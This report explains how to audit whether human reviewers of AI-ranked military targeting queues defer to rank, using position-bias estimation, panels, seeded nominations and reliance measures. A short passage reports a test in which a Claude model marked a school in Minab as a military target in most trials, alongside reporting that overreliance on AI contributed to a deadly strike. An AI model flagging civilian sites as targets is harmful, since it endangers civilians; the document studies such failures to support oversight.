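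A military campaign may violate this assumption. Most nominations might be fixed sites that analysts have studied for years in the opening days, but mobile launchers that appeared once in drone footage two weeks later. If the organization updates its software in between, approvals can fall because the evidence is weaker, because commanders have ordered more caution, or because reviewers are exhausted. The auditor could mistake any of these changes for an effect of rank.

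Comparing nominations that the update moves down with those it moves up gives some protection. The auditor runs both versions on all the stored queues and finds two groups:

| Group | Approval before the update | Approval after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Old version ranks second, new version seventh | 80% | 60% |
| Old version ranks seventh, new version second | 60% | 60% |

The figures fit a general drop of 10 points combined with a rank effect of 10 points, which lowers approval in the first row and raises it in the second. The rank effect is half the difference between the two changes, (0 − (−20))/2 = 10 points. Rank alone doesn't explain the 20-point fall in the first row, because approvals in the second row should then have risen, and they stayed flat.

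This calculation works only if the general drop and the effect of rank were the same size in both groups. An update made for the campaign could easily break the first condition. Suppose commanders decide that launchers matter most, and engineers change the model to rank them higher. Reviewers, who have heard the same orders, approve more launchers wherever they appear in the ranking. The nominations that moved up would then gain approvals even if rank had no effect on reviewers.

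### One score at many ranks

An organization that has used only one model can still compare nominations that have the same score but different ranks. In the earlier example, a score of 0.71 ranks fourth on a quiet day and twelfth on a busy one. But reviewers have less time per file on the busy day, so they may examine even the top-ranked files less thoroughly. The position-based model cannot account for this because it gives each position a single propensity. Fang and colleagues extend the model so that propensity can also depend on context, such as the type of query or the number of candidates.

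A further experiment on the arXiv search engine, with about 138,600 queries from May to December 2018, showed that context matters. Random swaps showed that propensity varied with position quite differently for queries containing operators such as "AND" or "OR" than for simpler ones. Users who typed simple queries seemed to look further down the list, possibly because they were exploring a subject rather than looking up a particular paper. For both types of query, intervention harvesting produced curves similar to those from the swaps. Reviewers may also go through a queue of 12 differently from a queue of 60, so an auditor should at least estimate propensity separately for each.

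Comparing queues of equal length removes the most obvious difference in workload, but others remain. A nomination with a score of 0.71 can rank first in a weak queue of 20 and twelfth in a strong one. It may look better next to weak nominations, through the interference discussed earlier. The strong queue may also come from a day when the enemy was moving many vehicles. A vehicle that scores 0.71 that day may be more likely to be a real target than one with the same score on a quiet day.

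The comparison is much fairer if the software randomly assigns each day's nominations to several reviewers. If it divides 40 nominations into four queues of 10, the nomination with the tenth-highest score will rank third in its queue on average, but it can rank anywhere from first to tenth, and it ranks first in about 7 percent of assignments. Chance alone determines its rank, and all four reviewers have the same number of nominations on the same day. The nominations ranked above it also vary with the assignment, so the auditor measures the effect of being low in a strong queue, not the effect of display position alone. An organization may already assign work this way without thinking of it as an experiment.

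### Estimating relevance and propensity together

Wang and colleagues developed a regression method to avoid shuffling, and it needs only one ranking program. The method is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for data with unobserved parts. It starts with guesses for propensity and relevance and improves them in turn.

Suppose the current guesses are a propensity of 0.5 at position 5 and a relevance of 0.6 for the results there. A click settles both questions, since the model assumes that users click only on results they have examined and found relevant. A missing click has three possible explanations, and their probabilities add up to 0.7, the chance of no click:

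| Explanation for a missing click | Probability | Share of missing clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Examined, not relevant | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 29% |
| Not examined, relevant | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 43% |
| Not examined, not relevant | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 29% |

The procedure therefore treats each unclicked result as having a 29 percent chance of having been examined. If users clicked on 40 of 100 results with the same starting estimates, the new propensity is (40 + 60 × 0.29)/100, or about 0.57. To update relevance, the procedure similarly labels each clicked result as relevant, and each unclicked one as relevant with a probability of 43 percent. It then trains a set of decision trees to predict these labels from features such as the result's age or how well it matches the query. The predictions become the new relevance estimates, and the cycle repeats. In email search, the estimates stabilized after about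 10 rounds.

In the original tests, Wang and colleagues had about four million queries a week from each service, and expectation-maximization gave propensity estimates fairly close to those from random swaps. They also tried a simpler method that many auditors would think of first, predicting clicks from the ordinary features plus position. When position is closely related to the other features, the way such a model splits the effect between them can be almost arbitrary. Its estimates of the position effect were further from the swap results on both services, yet in file search it predicted clicks slightly better than expectation-maximization did. An auditor who chose between models by how well they predict approvals could therefore pick the one with the worse estimate of the rank effect.

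Expectation-maximization did much worse in the Google Drive test by Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom, including Wang, had helped develop the method. Intervention harvesting came close to the swap results on the same data, while the estimates from expectation-maximization were substantially off and raw click rates were even further off.

The relevance model is the likely weakness. Fang and colleagues point out that learning every document's relevance from clicks is as hard as building a good search engine, so the model will usually contain errors that bias the propensities. In the earlier example of two trucks, the log omitted one truck's stop at a weapons depot. A relevance model would therefore rate both trucks the same and attribute the difference in approval to examination.

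### What the log can identify

Expectation-maximization always produces numbers, even if the data cannot determine them. Suppose a machine never varies its order, and reviewers approve 72 percent of nominations at rank 1 and 36 percent at rank 2. Two explanations fit these rates equally well:

| | Propensity at ranks 1 and 2 | Relevance at ranks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers examine rank 2 half as often | 0.9 and 0.45 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
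| Nominations at rank 2 are half as good | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.4 |

The second explanation is the first with the propensity at rank 2 doubled and the relevance of every nomination there halved. Both give the same predicted approval rates, so the rank effect is not identifiable from these data.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyze the same problem in the two-tower models that many companies use. One tower estimates an item's relevance from its features, and the other estimates the effect of its position. The model adds the two estimates to get the log-odds of a click, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. A parameter shift adds a constant Δ_k to the position effect at rank k and subtracts it from the relevance of the items shown there. If those items appear at no other rank, the shift leaves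 every prediction unchanged, whatever the value of Δ_k.

A nomination that appears at more than one rank restricts these shifts. Suppose two reviewers independently assess the same nomination, one seeing it at rank 1 and the other at rank 2. Its relevance has only one value, so the auditor must subtract the same constant from it at both ranks, which leaves the difference between the two ranks' position effects unchanged.

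*Identifiability Matters* (Chen et al., 2023) gives the general rule. It uses a graph with a point for each rank and a line between two ranks whenever at least one nomination has appeared at both. Relevance is identifiable, up to one common factor, if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path leads from any rank to any other. The proof that a connected graph is sufficient follows a path and applies the argument about the shared nomination at each step. A connected graph is also necessary, because if the graph falls into two separate parts, doubling every propensity in one part and halving the relevance of its nominations changes no prediction.

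If some nominations link ranks 1, 2 and 3, and others link ranks 4 and 5, the auditor can compare rank 1 with rank 3 but not with rank 4. A single nomination seen at both 3 and 4 would connect the graph and satisfy the theorem. But the theorem assumes unlimited data, and here comparisons between the two groups of ranks would depend on a handful of decisions about one nomination. Hager and colleagues also warn that a real data set may have too few such links to be useful. Randomly assigning software versions creates links without showing any nomination twice, because the nominations that land at two ranks are alike on average.

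The leftover common factor matters more to an auditor than to a search company. Data from a connected graph might show that reviewers examine rank 10 half as often as rank 1. The actual rates could be 50 and 100 percent, or 20 and 40 percent. Either pair gives the same correction for training a search engine, but in the second case reviewers leave most of the nominations ranked first unexamined.

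### A queue sorted by one fixed model

In an ordinary targeting log, each nomination probably appears once, at the rank the machine gave it. The graph then has a point for each rank and no connections. Hager and colleagues conclude that data from a single ranking program that never varies its order are unsuitable for a model that estimates each item's relevance separately.

Similar items can provably take the place of repeated ones. Consider a graph that links two ranks if items with nearly the same features have appeared at both. If this graph is connected and relevance changes smoothly with the features, the position effects are approximately identifiable. The remaining uncertainty depends on how close the items are. If two items' features are a distance x apart, and relevance can change by at most L per unit of distance, the possible shifts in the position effects at the two ranks can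 differ by at most 2Lx. With L = 0.5 and x = 0.1, this limit is 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which would change an approval rate of 50 percent by about 2.5 percentage points.

For a fixed targeting model, this overlap can come only from differences between queues. If trucks with three sources and a recent depot visit rank fourth on some days and twelfth on others, they connect ranks 4 and 12. If the top nomination always has far more evidence than the rest, nothing connects rank 1 to the other ranks. A model with a smooth formula for merit will still give an estimate for rank 1, but only by extending the formula to nominations of a kind never seen at lower ranks.

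Adding features makes close matches rarer. Two trucks may match on type and number of sources but differ once the auditor adds speed, location, time of day and image quality. But a model with too few features may leave out something that affected the ranking. Hager and colleagues recognize this tradeoff and recommend collecting some randomized data when possible.

The researchers used simulations to measure how missing features distort the estimates. The data came from 31,531 Bing queries, with 136 features for each document. They trained a strong ranking program on all 136 features and simulated a million user sessions in which the odds of a click at position k were 1/k of the odds at position 1. Because they had chosen this effect, they could check whether a two-tower model recovered it. They also varied how often a user saw a random order instead of the program's ranking.

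When the model matched the simulated users' behavior and had the right features, it recovered the position effect even if the order never varied. A model with a separate relevance value for each document failed when the order was fixed, but succeeded once some sessions used a random order. A good ranking therefore causes no bias by itself if the model is correct and identifiable from the data.

The estimated position effects were wrong when the ranking program used all 136 features and the two-tower model had only 100. The errors grew as the order became less random, and some error remained even when the order was completely random. Giving more weight to documents in positions where they rarely appeared removed the extra error caused by the ranking, provided that some sessions were random. It couldn't help with a fixed order, because a given document never appeared in most positions. Hager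 and colleagues call their simulations highly idealized, and an actual log has fewer decisions and less predictable users.

An auditor of a targeting queue is likely to lack relevant features, as the model with 100 features did. The machine may use hours of video and intercepted signals, while the log stores a dozen columns. Checking the fitted model's average error at each rank wouldn't reveal the problem, because fitting adjusts each position effect until that average is zero. Adding the machine's score as a feature helps, since the score summarizes how the machine used the evidence. But the auditor then needs the same scores to appear at different ranks, and the score still leaves out anything that only the reviewer knew.

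### When reviewers approve without examining

Search users don't click on results they haven't seen, but reviewers can approve by default, so the chance of approval has two parts:

P(approve) = e × m + (1 − e) × d

Here e is the chance that the reviewer examines the nomination, m is the chance of approval if they do, and d is the chance of default approval if they don't. If d is zero, this is the position-based model again, with e as the propensity and m as the relevance.

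Suppose m is 0.5 and reviewers examine 90 percent of nominations at the top of the queue but 30 percent at rank 20. The effect on approvals depends on what they do with the nominations they don't examine.

| Chance of default approval | Approval at the top | Approval at rank 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 15% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 54.5% | 81.5% | 1.50 |

In every row, reviewers examine rank 20 a third as often as the top rank. A swap experiment gives the correct ratio only in the first row. In the last row, an analyst using the search-engine formula would conclude that reviewers examine rank 20 one and a half times as often as the top rank.

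The swap still correctly measures the rank effect. For a move from the top to rank 20, the effect is the change in the examination rate multiplied by the difference between m and d. With default approval at 0.95, that is (0.3 − 0.9) × (0.5 − 0.95) = 0.27, a rise of 27 percentage points. The effect is positive because reviewers approve more nominations when they don't read the files. If they approved examined and unexamined nominations at the same rate, the effect would be zero no matter how few they examined.

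An auditor can test whether the position-based model fits by analyzing strong and weak nominations separately. Under that model, moving nominations from the top to rank 20 multiplies the approval rate by the same factor in both groups. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of the strong nominations they examine, 10 percent of the weak ones they examine, and 95 percent of all nominations they don't examine. The move to rank 20 then raises approval of strong nominations from 90.5 to 93.5 percent, a factor of 1.03, and approval of weak ones from 18.5 to 69.5 percent, a factor of 3.8.

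The additive two-tower model also fails here. It assumes that moving to rank 20 changes the log-odds by the same amount for every nomination, but the increase is about 0.4 for the strong nominations and 2.3 for the weak ones. AllPairs also assumes a common factor for all nominations, so an auditor who suspects default approval should directly compare the weighted approval rates for each pair of positions.

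Search researchers have a similar problem called trust bias, in which users sometimes click on a highly ranked result that doesn't suit them because they trust the search engine. In *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020), Vardasbi and colleagues prove that inverse propensity weighting cannot correct for trust bias except in trivial cases. They propose an affine correction that adjusts the weight of each click and also penalizes items shown at positions with high trust bias. Without trust bias, it reduces to ordinary inverse propensity weighting.

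"Affine" means that the chance of a click follows a straight line that need not pass through zero. The default-approval model has this form because the approval rate at any given rank is e × m + (1 − e) × d, where e is the slope and (1 − e) × d is the constant. At rank 20 in the example, the slope is 0.3 and the constant is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Dividing the observed approval rate of 0.815 by 0.3, as inverse propensity weighting would, gives 2.7, which cannot be a probability. Subtracting the constant first gives (0.815 − 0.665)/0.3 = 0.5, the correct value of m.

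Trust bias adds unwarranted clicks near the top of the list, while default approval adds unwarranted approvals wherever reviewers stop reading, which may be near the bottom. Both may occur in the same queue.

### Recovering examination from two groups

The auditor usually knows neither e nor d, but can find both from the approval rates for two groups of nominations with known values of m. Replays and test nominations may provide such groups.

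Suppose m is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and the software shows nominations from both groups at rank 20. Reviewers approve 93.5 percent of the first group and 69.5 percent of the second. Default approval adds the same 66.5 points to both rates, so it disappears when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other:

e = (0.935 − 0.695)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24/0.8 = 0.3

The auditor can then calculate the chance of default approval from either group's approval rate. The second group's rate gives (0.695 − 0.3 × 0.1)/0.7 = 0.95. At the top, where the approval rates are 90.5 and 18.5 percent, the examination rate is (0.905 − 0.185)/0.8 = 0.9. Unlike a swap, which gives only the ratio of the examination rates, this method also gives the rates themselves.

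If trust in the ranking also makes reviewers more lenient toward the files they examine, the estimate of d will be wrong. Suppose this leniency adds 5 percentage points to m in both groups at the top, so that approval rises to 95 and 23 percent. The difference is still 72 points, so the auditor correctly estimates e as 0.9. But the estimate of d becomes (0.23 − 0.09)/0.1 = 1.4. The auditor can spot the error in this case because a probability cannot exceed 1, but a smaller effect might produce a believable value.

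The method also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to examine nominations from both groups, which may not be true if the list shows a thumbnail or short description. Suppose reviewers at rank 20 open only 10 percent of the strong-looking nominations but half of the weak-looking ones, and approve 95 percent of those they leave unopened. They then approve 94.5 percent of the strong group and 52.5 percent of the weak group. The formula gives e = 0.42/0.8 = 0.525, which is higher than the true examination rate in either group.

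Targeting software can record which files a reviewer opens. Search researchers lack this evidence when users need to examine only the list itself. In this example, if the two groups are equally large, the log would show that reviewers opened 30 percent of the files. The auditor would then know that the estimate of 52.5 percent of nominations examined was wrong, unless reviewers had seen the evidence somewhere else.

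## Telling justified use of the rank from deference to it

Suppose an audit shows that reviewers are more likely to approve the same nomination when it ranks higher. This doesn't prove they are doing anything wrong, because a good ranking contains information, and a reviewer who uses it may make fewer mistakes than one who ignores it.

### The case for using the rank

In the earlier comparison of approval rates, 90 percent of the nominations in the top half of the machine's queues have merit, compared with 60 percent in the bottom half. Suppose a reviewer opens one file from each half and finds in both that the vehicle parks outside a family home every night. This is three times as common among nominations without merit as among those with it, and the machine's ranking doesn't take it into account.

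Before opening the files, the reviewer should put the odds of merit at 9 to 1 for the first nomination and 6 to 4 for the second. The files contain identical evidence, which divides both odds by three, leaving 3 to 1 and 1 to 2, or probabilities of 75 and 33 percent. A reviewer who approves anything above 50 percent will therefore approve the first and reject the second. If an experimenter switched the two ranks, the decisions would switch too.

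A reviewer who ignored the rank would start from the overall average of 75 percent for both nominations and end at 50 percent for both. Approving both would be right 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 71 percent for approving the first and rejecting the second. On this account, a rank effect of zero would mean that the reviewer was ignoring useful information.

### Evidence counted twice

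The calculation assumes that the machine did not use the evidence in the file. If it did, the reviewer may count that evidence twice. Suppose a truck would have a 33 percent chance of merit without its recent visit to a weapons depot. Such visits are three times as common among nominations with merit as among those without, so the machine raises the chance to 60 percent and ranks the truck accordingly. The reviewer starts from the machine's 60 percent, finds the depot visit in the file and triples the odds again, reaching 82 percent. A reviewer who requires 75 percent would approve a nomination that should have failed.

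To avoid this, reviewers need to know what evidence the machine used. An organization could test for double counting by replaying closed cases and marking the evidence that already went into the score in half the files. If the rank effect is smaller in the marked files, reviewers had probably been counting that evidence twice.

### The duty to verify

The law of armed conflict raises a different objection. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but many lawyers regard this duty as customary law that binds every state. The duty applies to each target, so a commander can't satisfy it by pointing out that 90 percent of highly ranked nominations are genuine if someone could have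 opened the file on the target in question.

A defender of rational use can answer that all evidence is uncertain and that a careful commander should take a reliable ranking into account. The two positions are compatible when a reviewer examines the file and uses the rank to settle a doubt that nobody could feasibly have resolved by checking further. They conflict over default approvals. If a reviewer had time to open a file but didn't, and nobody else had verified the target, an accurate ranking doesn't make up for the missing check.

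### Rank effects that evidence can't explain

If reviewers know that the software has shuffled the queue at random and they can't see the machine's ranks, a nomination's place in the queue gives them no information about its merit. If they still approve 90 percent of the nominations in the top half and 60 percent of those in the bottom half, reasonable inference from the order can't explain the gap. Tiredness or lack of time may explain it but wouldn't justify it. Reviewers may also doubt that the queue was shuffled, so it would help to let them start the shuffle themselves.

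An approval rate that rises further down the machine's queue is also hard to justify, because a low rank is evidence against a nomination. The earlier model of default approval produces this pattern when reviewers stop reading and approve the remaining nominations.

A jump in approval at a tier boundary is more ambiguous. Reviewers who see only the label "high priority" can reasonably infer that the nomination comes from a better group, even if it barely qualified. But if the screen also shows scores of 79.9 and 80.1, the label adds almost no information about merit. A large jump would then need another explanation, such as the protection from blame that Albright thought influenced the Kentucky judges.

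Between these cases, an auditor needs to know which nominations had merit to tell whether reviewers give the rank too much weight. This requires a measure of merit that is independent of both the rank and the original decision.

### Re-review by a panel

An organization can ask a panel of experienced reviewers to reassess a random sample of past nominations. The software removes the score, rank, tier and first decision from each file, and shuffles the order. The sample has to include rejections as well as approvals from every part of the queue. With a panel that never errs, the first two hypothetical reviewers from the earlier comparison would no longer look alike:

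| | Reviewer A, who reads every file | Reviewer B, who goes by position |
|---|---|---|
| Top-half approvals without merit | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Bottom-half approvals without merit | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Top-half rejections with merit | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Bottom-half rejections with merit | 0 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

Real panels make mistakes. If the panel misjudges 10 percent of nominations at random, 10 percent of A's approvals will appear to lack merit in each half, compared with 18 percent of B's in the top half and 42 percent in the bottom half. A and B are still easy to tell apart. Having two panels judge the same files independently gives some idea of how often they err.

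The panel also needs the evidence that the machine used. Suppose the machine analyzed ten hours of video and the file contains three still images. A reviewer who trusted a high rank may have been right to do so, but a panel that sees only the stills could count the approval as a mistake.

The most direct test of justified use combines the panel with an experiment. The software shows the rank in a randomly chosen half of the queues and hides it in the rest. The panel then judges the nominations from both halves. If reviewers who see the rank make fewer wrong approvals without making more wrong rejections, the rank is helping them. The Dane County trial, which used later arrests instead of a panel, found no detectable gain in accuracy from the risk score.

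A panel can't correct an error in the evidence it is given. In February 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Bloomberg later reported that outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and overreliance on AI all contributed, and that some Central Command personnel had leaned too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A panel given the same outdated images might also have approved the school as a target. The organization should therefore collect fresh evidence for at least part of the sample.

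Replacing the panel with a language model would be cheaper but could introduce new errors. Vals, a company that tests AI models, gave several models public satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, which showed a wall between the school and the neighboring military compound. When asked to identify military targets, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials. The test doesn't show that any of these models contributed to the strike.

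### Seeded nominations

An organization can also insert nominations whose correct answer it knows. Airports do this with threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of real luggage, the software occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb. Once the screener has responded or let the bag pass, the software reveals that the threat was fictitious and records whether the screener caught it.

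The airport method has several known weaknesses. Screeners may learn to recognize the stored pictures or notice flaws in how the software inserts them. A low detection rate can mean that the pictures were hard, such as a picture of a gun seen end-on in a crowded suitcase. Each screener sees only a few inserted threats per shift, so a reliable individual score can take months. Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. If inserted threats are much more common than real ones, the results may overstate how alert screeners would be without them.

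For a targeting queue, the most useful seeds are invalid nominations with decisive evidence in the file, such as a recent photograph of children in a playground. Suppose this evidence is 1,000 times as common at sites without merit as at sites with it. Even a reviewer who gives the rank its full weight should put the chance of merit at 0.9 percent in the top half and 0.15 percent in the bottom half. The reviewer should reject the nomination either way. If the software assigns the seeds random ranks, and reviewers approve 20 percent of those near the top but 5 percent of those near the bottom, rational use of the ranking can't explain the 15-point gap.

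The auditor also needs to plant valid nominations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the invalid ones. Reviewers who learn that the organization plants bad nominations at high ranks may trust the ranking less, which would be sensible but would change the behavior the auditor wants to measure.

The greatest danger is that someone acts on an approved seed. The software has to block approved seeds before they reach anyone who can order a strike, and the organization has to test that block beforehand. Using seeds only in exercises avoids this risk.

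### Outcomes that nobody sees

Events after the decision are an incomplete measure of merit, because strikes provide evidence only about approved nominations. If a strike destroys a launcher, the approval was presumably correct, and if it kills a family, something went wrong. A rejected launcher may fire the next day and expose the mistake, but if nothing happens, the site may have been harmless or the launcher may have moved.

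These selective outcomes can make a good ranking look bad. Suppose 90 percent of top-half nominations and 60 percent of bottom-half nominations have merit. A reviewer approves all 100 top-half nominations without reading them but checks the bottom half so carefully that only 50 nominations, all genuine targets, get through. Later investigations confirm 90 percent of the top-half approvals and all of the bottom-half ones, so an auditor who looks only at outcomes might conclude that the machine ranks nominations backward. Keeping a random sample of rejected nominations under surveillance would supply some of the missing outcomes.

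The recorded outcomes of approved strikes can also be wrong. After a US strike near El Buur, Somalia, on April 1, 2018, Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported. An auditor who relied on the first announcement would have recorded the approval as correct. A later Pentagon inquiry accepted the two deaths but found that personnel had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Assessors who use the same images and assumptions as the people who approved a strike are likely to repeat the original error.

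Some outcomes remain unresolved. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* relays a report about strikes in southern Somalia in November 2025, after which residents reported deaths and injuries. Africa Command confirmed the strikes but said the information on 10 to 12 civilian deaths did not meet its standard, which requires responsibility to be more likely than not. A UN-led network recorded 12 deaths in the area but could not tell which forces caused each one. An auditor should record such cases as unknown, since an unproven allegation doesn't establish that the target was valid.

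### Inferring from outcomes outside the military

Outside investigators have even less information. In November 2026, Airwars, which documents civilian harm, published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's introduction. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates Maven's arrival at an airbase there to December 2017, based on Manson's reporting. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version that Shabibi published in The Intercept.

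| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes with casualties rose by about 6 percentage points on these rounded figures, with a standard error of about 5, so chance alone could have produced that increase.

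Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Around the same time, officers lower in the chain of command were allowed to authorize strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian harm without Maven. According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi acknowledges these factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from enough cases.

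Even the number of US strikes is uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so a Somali government reference to "international partners" is weak evidence of American involvement. Outsiders also cannot tell which strikes used AI. A February 2024 strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and a senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When Airwars and The Independent later asked about the strike, a US military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) that there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes.

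Knowing that a machine found a target doesn't tell us how a person decided to approve it. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and his two friends who died were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi describes the detection and the order, but the public account doesn't show what the commander checked before giving the order.

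The Somalia analysis is a reasonable challenge to the claim that Maven made strikes safer, because the available figures don't show an improvement. But the same casualties could have resulted from careful approvals under looser rules or from approvals given without thought.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Researchers with access to internal records can do more about missing outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges saw this assessment and information the algorithm hadn't used, such as details of the current charge and the defendant's mental health. Between October 2016 and March 2020, they overrode 12 percent of the recommendations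 to release and 54 percent of those to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A judge may override the algorithm out of leniency rather than disagreement about risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. This was difficult because some people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved.

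Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, Angelova and colleagues could estimate how often misconduct would occur if every defendant were released, including those in jail. Suppose that, among defendants below a given risk score, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct from 12 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it from 14 percent. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16 percent for the whole group. They repeated this for many risk scores and found similar results with other ways of extending the trend.

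At the same release rates, the judges' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent outperformed it. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Less deference would therefore have made many of these judges' decisions worse. Counting overrides wouldn't have identified the better judges, because the better and worse ones overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing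 an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires, while doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

An armed force could use the same method, with stricter and more lenient reviewers in place of the judges, if it assigned nominations to reviewers at random and had reliable outcomes for the ones they approved. But the method also requires a well-defined objective. Bail judges in this city were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas a reviewer may also have to weigh expected civilian harm against military value.

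The bail result also depends on the quality of the algorithm. Bot Mutiny cites Manson's finding that the first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate at detecting objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Overriding a machine this inaccurate would be much easier to justify, though current models may be far better.

### Measuring reliance in both directions

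If reviewers can trust a machine too little as well as too much, an auditor needs a measure that captures both errors. Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when people follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. By that standard, a reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation has relied too much, even if the machine was much more likely to be right and the reviewer could not have known about the error.

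Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead define reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine when its recommendation differs from the person's own judgment:

reliance = P(final decision = machine's recommendation | machine's recommendation ≠ own judgment)

They compare this with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and knows how likely each recommendation is to be right. Suppose a reviewer and a machine disagree about 100 nominations, of which 60 are fixed sites and 40 are vehicles. The machine is right on 80 percent of the sites and 30 percent of the vehicles, and the reviewer's own judgment is right on the rest. Only the type of target helps predict which of them is right. The reviewer ends up following the machine on 50 sites and 30 vehicles.

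| Way of deciding | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always use own judgment | 40 |
| Always follow the machine | 60 |
| Follow the machine on sites only (ideal) | 76 |
| Follow the machine 80 times, in the best cases | 68 |
| What the reviewer did | 58 |

Ideal reliance here is 60 percent, and the reviewer's is 80 percent. Relying too much loses 76 − 68 = 8 correct decisions, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Following the machine in the wrong cases loses another 68 − 58 = 10, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by 16, the number of correct decisions that ideal reliance gains over always following the machine, which gives 0.50 and 0.63. A general warning to trust the machine less would address only the reliance loss. To reduce the discrimination loss, the organization could show reviewers how accurate the machine has been for each type of target.

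To apply this to a targeting queue, the organization would first have to turn a rank into a recommendation, for example by treating "high priority" as advice to approve. It would also need an independent measure of merit and a scoring rule that weighs wrong approvals against wrong rejections. The example weighs them equally, which few people would accept when a wrong approval can kill civilians.

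The reviewer's own judgment is the hardest part to obtain, because an ordinary log contains only the final decision. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judge each case alone and then again with the machine's advice. Reviewers could do the same in a replay, first with the rank hidden and then with it visible. A second group should judge the files twice without seeing the rank, since some people change their minds on a second reading. But the replay makes reviewers form an opinion before they see the rank, so it can't measure how often they approve a nomination in live work without forming one.

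## What must be recorded and how many decisions are needed

Most of the other data for an audit is easy to record while reviewers work and very hard to reconstruct later. The software already generates nearly all of it, so the organization mainly has to stop discarding it.

### A complete record of one decision

In the invented queue from the first section, the reviewer approved nomination D without opening its file. A full record of that decision might look like this:

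| Field | Entry for D | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Queue as displayed | A to H, in that order | Shows what surrounded D and how many nominations the reviewer could have approved |
| Score, rank and tier at decision time | 0.7104, fourth, "high priority" | Allows comparisons at the tier boundary and between near-ties |
| Display position | Fourth | Can differ from rank in an experiment |
| Order assigned | Machine order, chosen at random with a probability of one half | Allows a valid test of an experiment |
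| Model version | 3.2 | Separates the effect of an update from other changes |
| Re-sorting and filtering | None | Shows whether the reviewer changed the list |
| Evidence opened | None, 0 seconds | Gives a rough sign of examination |
| Reviewer code | R17 | Separates strict reviewers from lenient ones |
| Decision, time and reason | Approved at 09:14:32, no reason given | Provides the outcome |
| Later reversal | A second reviewer rejected D at 11:05 | Points to possible errors |

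The record has to include nominations that the reviewer never opened or reached, because an approval rate depends on how many nominations there were to approve. It also has to include any filters the reviewer used. If a reviewer sets the screen to show only "high priority" nominations, E to H never appear. Without a record of the filter, the auditor would think the reviewer had seen those four and passed them over.

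A reversal needs its own log entry. If the software replaces "approved" with "rejected" at 11:05, the log no longer contains the first reviewer's decision, which is the one the audit is about. Reviewers' written reasons are weak evidence of whether rank mattered, since reviewers may not know whether it influenced them, but the reasons can reveal information that was not available to the machine.

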